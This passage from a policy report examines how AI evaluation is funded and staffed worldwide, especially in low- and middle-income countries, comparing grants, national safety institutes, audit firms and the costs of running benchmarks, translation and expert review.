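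Outsiders who investigate a system without its owner's cooperation have much less money. In South and Southeast Asia, the Pulitzer Center offers up to $20,000 for AI accountability projects by teams that pair a journalist with an academic or a member of a civil society group. The projects run from October 2026 to March 2027. A team can collect documents, interview people and perhaps run a modest test, but it will need other funding to check the system again the following year.

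The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* explicitly lists evaluation and auditing as areas the foundation supports. The foundation funds research that strengthens these methods, along with policy work and networks of practitioners. But it does not accept unsolicited proposals, which puts testing groups without contacts among American funders at a disadvantage.

### The large public-interest pledges

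**Current AI** launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025 with $400 million and hopes to reach $2.5 billion over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its backers, lists three priorities: data, openness and accountability. Accountability includes frameworks for transparency, which could involve testing but might also be only documents. The launch announcement reserves no share of the money for evaluators.

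**Humanity AI**, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists its first joint awards: ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for a project on how American communities can influence AI. The recipients include Partnership on AI, which published the Dias brief on assurance. The grants' stated purposes are mostly policy research, advocacy, journalism and public participation, and none is to test a particular AI system. The remaining $10 million is for an open call limited to work based in the United States, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*.

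The **Patrick J. McGovern Foundation** publishes a one-line purpose for every grant, so its spending is the easiest to examine. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists 149 grants for 2025, worth $75.8 million. On a generous reading, five of these pay for testing or assessing AI systems. The most relevant is a $750,000 grant to Audere to build tools that evaluate and improve health applications based on language models. The other four cover risk assessments of products for young people, tests for online discrimination, the risks of large language models, and information tools for newsrooms and civil society. The five grants come to $2.9 million, just under 4 per cent of the total, and none of their descriptions names a low- or middle-income country.

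Other grants on the list pay to expand systems in such countries. Jhpiego, a health organisation, receives $700,000 to extend the use of a tool that scores the risk of HIV patients in Nigeria. Such a tool could miss the patients who most need help, or work worse in one region than another. Jhpiego may well check for these faults, and the foundation's technical staff advise grantees on model evaluation, but the foundation does not publish a rule that someone outside both organisations must examine the tool.

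The **Gates Foundation–Anthropic partnership**, announced in May 2026, is worth $200 million over four years. The foundation will provide grants, programme design and expertise, and Anthropic will provide staff support and credits for its Claude models, according to Quartz (2026), which draws on Reuters. Neither partner has said how much of the $200 million is cash. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that the partnership is four times the size of the foundation's January agreement with OpenAI.

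Most of the partnership's work is in health, education and farming, and the largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries. As part of this work, Anthropic plans to help create benchmarks for health tasks, for education tools in the United States, sub-Saharan Africa and India, and for farming advice. It promises to release the education and farming benchmarks publicly, so other researchers could run them on rival models or find faults in the questions. These benchmarks would measure performance, and well-made ones would fill a gap. But Anthropic would be helping to decide what counts as a good answer from its own product, and its announcement does not provide for independent testing of the finished services.

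Galdon Clavell and Magaard reach a similar conclusion about the first three pledges. To their knowledge, none requires independent evaluation of deployed systems as a condition of funding. Eticas recommends such a condition and would gain from it because it sells audits, but the funders' own announcements are consistent with the finding.

### Which grants support a lasting team

| Grant or programme | Amount | Kind of evaluation | Who does it, and for how long |
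|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evidence Alliance | £2.75 million | Impact | J-PAL, IDinsight and the researchers they fund, study by study |
| Evidence for AI in Health | $60 million | Mostly impact, with some safety | Teams led from the regions concerned, for 3 to 24 months |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Not published | Safety, alongside policy work | A university laboratory; length of funding not published |
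| McGovern grant to Audere | $750,000 | Performance | Audere; length not published |
| Gates–Anthropic benchmarks | An unknown part of $200 million | Performance | Anthropic and partners, within a four-year programme |
| Pulitzer Center projects | Up to $20,000 each | Investigation of a system's effects | Journalists with academics or civil society groups, for about six months |

Impact evaluation has established organisations, J-PAL and IDinsight, with standing teams that can compete for each new grant. Safety evaluation has no clear equivalent among these recipients. The Cape Town hub is the best candidate because a public university can keep a laboratory open between grants, but it would need a permanent budget for engineers. Germany's GIZ has also paid for assessments of thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, one project at a time.

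An Emirates Foundation white paper, covered in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should fund. According to the paper, institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. A testing group on a two-year grant may have to spend much of its second year looking for the next one, and its best engineers have good reason to leave before the money runs out.

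### The estimate of $350–600 million a year

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate annual dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million and say it is concentrated in about a dozen institutions. They cite no source for the range and explain no method, so nobody else can check or reproduce it. They also do not name the institutions or say whether the range includes loans or company credits.

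Rethink Priorities gives a much lower estimate and explains how it was calculated. It started from *Funding AI for Good* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, who analysed 35 documents covering about $410 million in funding worldwide. Rethink removed the programmes for rich countries and counted half the value of programmes open to both rich and poorer countries. This left $302 million since 2017, or about $33 million a year.

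The Eticas range is roughly 11 to 18 times Rethink's estimate. Rethink gives less than a 5 per cent chance that its figure is wrong by more than a factor of ten, so the two estimates would conflict if they described the same thing, but they probably do not. Rethink averages over nine years, during which funding has probably grown, and leaves out calls for proposals that do not state a total. Its figure also predates the Gates–Anthropic partnership, which alone averages $50 million a year, though some of that is credits and some is for the United States. The Eticas range could therefore be about right for 2026, but nothing published supports it.

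Both estimates cover AI in development generally, not evaluation specifically. They include building a crop-disease app, collecting the photographs to train it and teaching farmers to use it. Of the 39 funding initiatives that Rethink found, 25 gave grants to organisations that put AI tools into use and only five, including the AI Evidence Alliance, supported research and evidence. Even those five mostly concern whether AI is useful. If evaluation received 1 per cent of the Eticas range, that would be $3.5 million to $6 million a year, but no record shows what the share actually is.

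Money from donors who specialise in AI safety is even harder to trace. There seems to be no public figure for how much of it reaches low- and middle-income countries. Rethink's estimate covers beneficial uses of AI, so it does not fill this gap. To produce a figure, someone would have to sort each safety funder's grants by where the work takes place, because a nonprofit registered in California may pay researchers in Nairobi, or may study Kenya without employing anyone there. The clearest example of a grant for AI safety in Africa, for the Cape Town hub, came from two governments' aid budgets.

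### Company credits and access to models

AI companies support this work mainly with their own products. In one accelerator that Rethink describes, each organisation receives about $500,000 in funding, $100,000 in credits from OpenAI, and advice from a philanthropic partner. Vota (2026), in another *Apply Now* notice, describes a $30 million Google.org competition for AI in government services. Winners receive up to $3 million each, plus Google cloud credits and help from the company's engineers. The competition pays for deploying systems, and the notice mentions training in responsible governance but no independent test.

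Without this kind of help, a small evaluation team may be unable to run a study at all. Credits cover the many thousands of queries that a careful test of a closed model may need, and loaned engineers can be just as valuable. One start-up in a developing country told Rethink that its AI engineers accepted about a third of what they could earn in Silicon Valley, which was still several times what most of their colleagues earned. Few nonprofits could pay even that much, and a modest grant would not make up the difference, so it helps when a company lends an engineer and keeps paying the salary.

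Evaluators who accept a company's credits depend on the firm whose model they are testing. The company can withdraw the credits or favour applicants who study subjects it finds comfortable, and a team that hopes for renewal may soften its conclusions without being asked. The records of these programmes do not show that any company has punished an unfavourable finding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard raise the more practical concern that, under the Gates–Anthropic partnership, many health, education and farming services will rely on one commercial model and may struggle when the subsidised access ends. An evaluator who also relied on subsidised access would lose the means to test those services just as their owners were cutting costs or switching to a cheaper model.

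An evaluator can limit each company's influence by taking credits from several competitors. Cash is safer than credits because the evaluator can spend it on any model. Even so, J-PAL's AI studies depend partly on Google.org and Amazon Web Services, whose parent companies sell AI. A team can also protect itself by agreeing in advance that it may publish without the company's approval, and by owning its test questions so that it can run them again elsewhere.

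Company philanthropy could soon exceed aid in this field. OpenAI's nonprofit arm has announced $25 billion for health and what it calls AI resilience, more than 80 times Rethink's estimate of all funding for beneficial AI in poorer countries since 2017. Rethink is unsure where the money will go. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* restricts grants from the nonprofit's existing community fund to charities that are based in the United States and work mainly there, which is discouraging for evaluators abroad.

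## Counts of institutes, firms and researchers by country

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of at least £60 million a year and access to leading models before their release. The budgets and staff numbers of the equivalent public bodies in India, Kenya, Brazil and China are unclear. Private evaluation is just as uneven. A British government study counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK in 2024. Poorer countries have university laboratories and nonprofits that can test a released model or audit a local system, but few have a customer or a government that pays for the work every year.

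### Public institutes

The table gives the latest figures for thirteen governments, though some figures date from 2024. The income groups are the World Bank's from July 2025.

| Government | Income group | Budget a year | Staff | Runs models | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High | £60 million (2026/27), with £120 million more promised over an unknown period | Over 100 technical | Yes | Yes |
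| United States | High | $10–11 million (2026) | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | High | Unknown; €46.5 million to set up the AI Office (2024) | Unknown | Among its duties; extent unknown | Unknown |
| Japan | High | Unknown | Unknown; many part-time | Among its duties; extent unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | High | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Singapore | High | Unknown; one grant of S$50 million (2022) | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
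| Canada | High | C$10 million (2024–2029) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | High | Unknown | Unknown | Among its duties; extent unknown | Unknown |
| Australia | High | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | Lower-middle | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | Unknown | A permanent team of unknown size | No public record of it | Unknown |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Unknown; under about $4.3 million for all AI oversight | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
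| China | Upper-middle | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Many of the bodies whose figures are listed as "unknown" belong to a ministry or a research centre, and the figure may well appear in a national budget under the parent's name, so a missing figure for South Korea or Australia is not evidence of a weak institute. Membership of the international network also does not show which countries run models, because a country can contribute to a joint test without running any, as Kenya did.

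The list also mixes established institutes with planned ones. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a study from a law university in Delhi, maps "existing and upcoming" institutes in eleven places, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China. It warns that newer institutes in poorer countries may struggle to get resources, and that the older institutes' experience may not apply to them.

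Governments often announce a single sum for several years, or for setting up an office, which makes budgets look larger than they are. Here are the same sums by the year:

| Body | Announced sum | Period | Sum per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £240 million | Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m ÷ 4 = £60m |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years, 2024 to 2029 | C$50m ÷ 5 = C$10m |
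| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Unknown | €15.5m if spent over three years, €9.3m over five |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From October 2022, end unknown | S$16.7m over three years, S$10m over five |
| AI oversight in Brazil's national plan | Under 0.5% of $4.25 billion, so under $21.3 million | Five years, 2024 to 2028 | $21.3m ÷ 5 = under $4.3m |

The British figures are the most definite. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. It calls these figures a guide and may move money between programmes. Flat funding also buys less as prices and salaries rise.

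AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government had promised the institute an additional £120 million. The Chancellor confirmed the funding in the Budget a few days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. It is unclear how many years the money covers. If it is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual budget to £100 million.

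Older summaries understate the British institute's funding. The institute received an initial investment of £100 million, and the Centre for Future Generations reported a further commitment to keep spending at the 2024/25 level until 2030. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from about late 2024, describes the funding as £100 million through 2030, which would be only about £14 million a year over the seven financial years from 2023/24.

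Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that the average institute has a budget of $10 million a year and a few dozen staff. The budget figure makes more sense as typical of institutes outside Britain, because it can't be a true average. Ten institutes averaging $10 million would spend $100 million in total, and the UK alone spends about $80 million. Subtracting that and the United States' $10 million would leave the other eight little more than $1 million each, yet Canada's has C$10 million.

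### What the budgets pay for

Even a correct annual budget says little about how much testing an institute can do. The EU's €46.5 million was for the whole AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, and safety is one of the office's five specialised units. Singapore's grant went to a centre for digital trust two years before that centre became the country's AI safety institute. Nobody outside seems to know how much was left by then, and the grant may now have run out. (Digital Watch gives the sum as "$50 million", which a reader could take for US dollars. The Centre for Future Generations converts it to US$37 million.)

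Part of Canada's money goes to research. Its institute works through the National Research Council, which handles government-directed projects, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, where investigators propose their own. Research grants may produce better tests later, but they don't give the government a team that can examine a new model at short notice.

The British institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which is outside its own budget. It shares those machines with other users, so the sum doesn't measure its own equipment, but it can run large tests without buying processors. The institute also gives grants worth more than £15 million in total.

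Staff numbers are hard to compare too. Japan's institute relies on part-time staff, including some of its leaders, who keep their jobs in industry. This keeps the institute up to date and probably saves money. But ten part-timers may do the work of three or four full-time evaluators, and any who test their own employer's products are doing second-party work.

The UK institute also had an advantage in recruitment. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Within 81 days of its founding, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days. Some AI companies told the centre that they worked with the UK institute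 because it did the best work, though this evidence is anecdotal and from 2024.

Even a well-funded new institute in Nairobi or Brasília would find few people locally who have tested a frontier model while working for the company that built it. It would have to train evaluators or persuade emigrants to return, and then keep them when foreign employers made better offers.

### The American centre

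The American institute, part of NIST, has early access to the most advanced models but little money. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, says Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11.0 million.

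The administration has asked for $28.0 million for the centre in the 2027 financial year, about a third of the current British budget. Congress had not approved the request when NIST presented the figures in June. The request would increase the centre's funding but cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which could hurt the centre if it relies on NIST's other scientists.

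The centre's legal position is also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. An authorisation permits funding but doesn't provide it, so the centre would still depend on each year's budget.

By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that one director was hired and fired within days in April and that the successor resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Former officials told AP that staff had been asked to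 report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and money.

A health ministry that can't test a frontier model itself can read for free what a richer country's institute has published about it. Once the American centre stopped publishing, ministries lost that source, even though the centre still had access to models before their release.

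The centre's purpose also limits how far a foreign government can rely on it. Gates and Szakal say that the larger budget would promote "global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors. The planned work includes analysing Chinese models and their vulnerabilities. The centre's tests may be excellent, but a government using them to choose between an American and a Chinese model would rely on an agency with a stake in the choice.

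The centre makes up for some of its size by working with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the centre developed with Scale AI, a company in San Francisco. Experts compiled the questions, evaluators with doctorates reviewed them, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered about half correctly on average, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Scale keeps the questions private. An institute in a country without such companies would have to find the chemists, write the questions and pay for the runs itself.

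### Regional networks and civil society

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five founders: Digital Futures Lab in India, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many poorer countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that civil society groups could fill part of the gap because they see how people use AI systems.

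The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an evaluation of health information systems, including whether language models help doctors

At least two of these, the language benchmarks and the health project, involve testing AI systems. The buying guidelines might do more for evaluation in the long run, because a ministry that requires test results from every supplier creates regular work for testers.

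The network's budget and staff are unknown. For now, it is best to count it as a collaboration between existing organisations, and to count evaluators under the organisations where they work. A university supports the Madras centre. Microsoft offered infrastructure and data at the launch, which carries the same risk of dependence as company credits.

Other bodies differ in how much they can do on their own. The Cape Town safety hub has support from a university and aid money. The Masakhane African Language Hub has a director and works on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. The UN-backed network of AI centres is mainly a set of contacts, like the Global South Network.

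Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, noted at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa, in China and through the UN. He asked them to coordinate and to focus on problems that need work across borders. A university laboratory may join three of these networks, in which case adding up their membership lists would count its few engineers three times.

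Counts by region also depend on which countries are classed as "Global South". At the launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called his country the only member of the international network from the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count two, because they include Singapore. Singapore is a high-income country with a well-funded institute, so including it makes poorer countries look better represented than they are.

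### Firms, certifiers and frontier evaluators

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that a 2024 British government study found 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in the UK. The industry employed more than 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The other 440 presumably sold it alongside something else, such as consulting, software or cybersecurity.

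Forecasts for the industry deserve even more caution. The British government expects its domestic market to exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. One private study puts the global market at $1.63 billion in 2023 and $276 billion in 2030, so the market would have to more than double every year for seven years. The 2023 figure is also odd, since the British industry alone contributed about $1.3 billion in 2024. The two studies evidently define the market differently.

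Britain is also trying to turn the work into a recognised profession. DSIT's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (2025) describes a plan for professional bodies and others to write a code of ethics and recommend routes to registration and certification. Qualifications would help buyers tell a competent auditor from a poor one. They could also put evaluators in Kenya or Colombia at a disadvantage if international clients came to expect a British certificate that was expensive to get from abroad.

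A company that wants to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, hires an accredited certification body to inspect its procedures and documents. Galdon Clavell and Magaard find that almost all the recognised accreditation bodies, the certifiers they approve and the certified organisations are in richer countries. India's accreditation body has only recently begun adapting its rules to cover the standard. They find very little uptake elsewhere in South Asia and in most of Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

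The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and what records it keeps, so a certificate would be a poor substitute for testing. A hospital could meet the standard and still use a program that misses disease in women. Certificate counts therefore show where the certification business has grown, but they are little evidence of which systems work.

Far fewer independent groups test frontier models, and the best-known are in the United States and Britain. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, is based in Berkeley, California. Apollo, which has tested Anthropic's models before release, started in London. Both developed close to the companies whose models they test, which makes it easier to hire engineers and meet developers in person.

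### Where the paid work comes from

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries comes mainly from funding. In their view, people train as auditors and set up firms once somebody requires audits and pays for them. Eticas has a commercial interest in this argument, but it plausibly explains how the British and American industries grew.

Audit laws create demand for evaluators. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. Employers have to pay for these audits, and an auditor with twenty such clients can hire permanent staff. State laws that require audits extend this demand to a larger market. The obvious weakness is that the client chooses the auditor and may prefer a lenient one, but the arrangement provides steady income, which few evaluators in poorer countries have.

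AI companies' pledges in 2026 to host outside evaluators are likely to have a similar effect on evaluations of frontier models. A host company will probably want people who can pass its security checks, sign its legal agreements and spend weeks at its offices. That favours groups already in California or London. An evaluator from Nairobi would also need a visa and somebody to pay the travel costs, and a team there with only two engineers could not easily send both away for a month.

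In most poorer countries, nothing comparable compels a company or ministry to buy an evaluation. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the New Delhi launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe" and that companies do not include safety in their financial planning. He was speaking about the industry in general, but his remark applies most where regulators are weak and customers have few alternatives.

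Demand alone might not build local capacity. If a government required audits, established foreign firms would be best placed to win the contracts. Experts in Africa and the Asia-Pacific gained some experience from the GIZ assessments, but the permanent organisation, Eticas, was in Europe. A new audit requirement would do more for local teams if it reserved part of the work for them, as the Evidence for AI in Health programme does with its grants.

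Capacity is also less closely tied to demand than the argument suggests. The United States has the world's largest AI companies and plenty of concern about their products, but its public centre has a small fraction of its British counterpart's budget. Public evaluators depend on governments choosing to fund them, and an active private market doesn't ensure that they will.

### Surveys of auditors and publications

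In 2022 Costanza-Chock and colleagues published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early attempt to count the people in this field. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that only 37 per cent of the practitioners surveyed had ever taken part in an audit, or about 56 people if all 152 answered that question. All ten leaders worked at American or British institutions.

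Some people who call themselves algorithmic auditors have never done an audit, so any directory of experts may overstate how many people do the work. This probably inflates counts more in rich countries, where the job title is fashionable. A statistician at an Indian nonprofit who checks welfare payments for errors may never call the work algorithmic auditing. The survey is also four years old and predates the public release of ChatGPT, which brought many new people into the field.

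The profession's leadership is similarly concentrated. The founding leaders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors all came from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada. Such bodies write codes of conduct and decide what counts as a competent audit. These leaders may not consider how an auditor should proceed when a ministry keeps its records on paper.

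Research publications follow the same pattern. In a 2025 systematic review of online platform audits, Urman and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the studies used Western samples, while 65 per cent of the authors had Western affiliations. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that some researchers outside the West also study Western users. Data on those users may be easier to get, or journals may find the results more interesting. Paying for more researchers in poorer countries would therefore not automatically produce more research about those countries. The review covers platforms such as search engines and social networks, and leaves out most of the systems that governments use.

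*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues, compared 186 reports that developers published with their models to 183 post-release evaluations. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Where few outsiders work, as in most low-resource languages, developers' less thorough reports may be the only evaluations available.

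All of these studies count what people publish or say about themselves, so they miss confidential work, such as the two Latin American audits that Eticas completed but whose reports were not released. They also miss teams inside ministries. An official who tests a supplier's software before a health ministry accepts it is doing evaluation, but appears on no list of institutes or firms and probably writes no papers. The studies could therefore miss a fair amount of skill in large middle-income countries such as Brazil and India, which have experienced public technology agencies.

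The counts also do not measure quality. A careful two-person team can find a fault that fifty people with a checklist overlook. Better measures would be whether an organisation has published its test data, whether others have reproduced its results, and whether anyone has changed a system because of those results. This information takes much longer to collect than names and addresses.

### Who can field which team

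The UK can assemble a team to test a frontier model before release and keep that team going for several years. The United States can too, as long as its centre keeps its staff. The EU has legal powers that both lack, but it is unclear how many evaluators it employs. China has its own frontier developers, and so presumably many engineers who could test their models, but it is hard to tell from outside how many work for a public evaluator. India has a large technical workforce and a safety institute, but no public record shows that it gets early access to foreign models. Kenya has an institute and belongs to the international network, but it would still need computers and developers' consent to test their models.

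Testing released models in local languages is within reach of many more countries. India has 22 official languages, and Abhishek Singh of the government's AI programme acknowledged at the New Delhi launch that it lacked benchmarks for them. The country has universities that can write the software and speakers who can judge the answers. African researchers have also shown that they can build such tests. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking, which translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A well-equipped laboratory in London might not think to test for this mistake, which a nurse who speaks the language would spot at once.

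A few institutions outside the richest countries have also examined deployed systems. They include a University of Buenos Aires laboratory and LibTech India, which analyses payments under India's rural employment scheme. GobLab, at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021, though the World Bank counts Chile as high-income. Teams like these already know the law and the agencies, so they could take on more audits fairly quickly if someone paid for the work and the agencies opened their records.

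A small or very poor country with only a few dozen AI specialists can't spare ten of them for a testing institute, and it may have only one or two systems a year that need a full audit. For now, it will probably have to borrow a team from a regional centre or hire one from abroad. It would still need at least one official who knows what to ask for and can tell whether the team has answered the question.

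## Measured costs of running an evaluation

Asking a cheap chatbot 6,000 questions five times each can cost less than $100 in model fees, while one run of a hard frontier test can cost $20,000. An eight-person team testing twelve new models a year in three local languages would need very roughly $385,000, mostly for salaries. Computing costs can therefore explain why few teams outside rich countries test the most advanced AI agents, but not why basic tests in local languages are missing.

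### What the African projects used

Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition took about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs), according to Adan and colleagues. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) assumes a rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a powerful GPU. At that price, the study's processor time would cost about $50. The study's 270 hours of curated training audio and 6,910 test samples must have cost far more to produce.

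Lelapa AI, a South African company, used eight A100 GPUs, covered by free Microsoft credits, to train and test its own small language model, InkubaLM. Testing alone would have required fewer. The fetal-ultrasound study needed even less hardware, using a single consumer graphics card.

IrokoBench had five sources of support: a dataset fund, Oracle, which gave credits, OpenAI, Google and Cohere. The team had to apply to each separately, which added paperwork to the work of getting computing. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, had no dedicated funding. They used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labellers. Paying the labellers even 10 cents a tweet would have added about $11,500.

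### The price of frontier tests

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of testing the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Over the same period, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, although the software engineering estimate is so uncertain that the price there may not have fallen at all.

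Both trends can hold because newer models use many more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the bill goes up tenfold. Costs therefore rise for a team testing what the newest model can do, but may fall for one testing the cheap model that a clinic actually uses.

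Agents are more expensive to test because they work through many steps and reread their own material as they go. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, a maths benchmark that gives a model one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems and stops each attempt at $300 or 72 hours, whichever comes first. Testing GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000, and it solved two problems. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and solved three more, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. Each solution cost between $47 and $1,384. Almost all the money went on failed attempts, which evaluators have to pay for because they can't know in advance which attempts will succeed.

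The table lists the cost of running each test once. The first figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, the last from Epoch AI, and the others from Hugging Face.

| Test | Task | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | $0.08 (median for models that offered the best value when priced) |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service by an agent | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
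| GAIA | Varied tasks for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved maths problems | About $20,000 |

Published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one agent run from its token counts and got $41.76, compared with the published figure of $489.29. The difference came from how the two calculations treated cached text, for which providers charge less.

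A single run is also weak evidence about an agent. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but only 25 per cent of the time when it had to get the same task right in all eight attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Hugging Face estimates that running all of those tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

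Teams can often shorten question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. They can shorten agent tests only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shortened tests are riskier for finding rare harms, because they may leave out the questions that matter most.

### Paying people

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) reports paying native speakers $549.78 to translate 1,020 short test items in South Africa and $355.86 for the same number in Nigeria, or about 54 and 35 cents an item. Translating the full benchmark took about two months, and language coordinators corrected poor translations before the translators were paid. At these rates, almost any funder could afford to translate a test set of a few thousand items, though writing new questions would cost more.

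Human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks, are much more expensive. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, METR collected 71 attempts by experts, each up to eight hours long. At an assumed $100 an hour, their pay would come to as much as $57,000, compared with $140 to $840 in GPU time for one pass by a model. But a baseline is largely a one-off cost, because later models can be compared with the same human results.

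Experts have to grade each new system's work afresh. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a project called First Proof in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 mathematical submissions, with two or three referees for each. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, must also be repeated for each system, and evaluators seldom publish what they pay for it. Five specialists working for a week at $100 an hour would cost $20,000 per model. A team in a lower-income country might pay local doctors or fraud investigators much less, but specialists in biological weapons or advanced hacking can charge international rates.

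### Why the same test can cost more in a poorer country

A tokenizer, the part of a language model that divides text into tokens, may treat a common English word as one token but split an Amharic word into several. Providers charge by the token, so the same question costs more in Amharic. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended earlier work on this problem in English and Japanese to 21 more languages.

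Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that GPT-4o's tokenizer used 2.37 times as many tokens for technical teaching material in Yoruba as in English. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script is not the only cause of higher token counts. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that the newest commercial tokenizer it tested used 6.8 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English. The Amharic figure comes from one legal text, and the paper's author founded a company that develops language models, but other researchers can repeat the count with public tools.

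*The Token Tax* (2025) warns that doubling the number of tokens can quadruple the cost of training a model. An evaluator's bill usually only doubles, because providers charge a fixed price per token. Text that needs more tokens also takes longer to process and uses more of the limited space a model has for input, so a long medical record that fits in English may not fit in Amharic.

Adan and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Solatorio and colleagues found that speakers of low-resource languages pay more for each useful answer, and that unstable currencies add to the problem because providers charge in dollars. If a currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, model queries cost 25 per cent more in local money. A team with a dollar grant might gain, because local salaries would cost it fewer dollars.

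Local computing is the other difficulty. Tsado and Lee (2024) report in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* that African researchers with donated cloud credits often have to wait for newer GPUs until users in the United States have finished with them. They also write that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an older A100. That works out to about $17 an hour, nearly seven times Hugging Face's price for the newer H100. Another of their examples implies $33 an hour, so some of these prices may be for machines with several GPUs.

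### The 5 per cent figure

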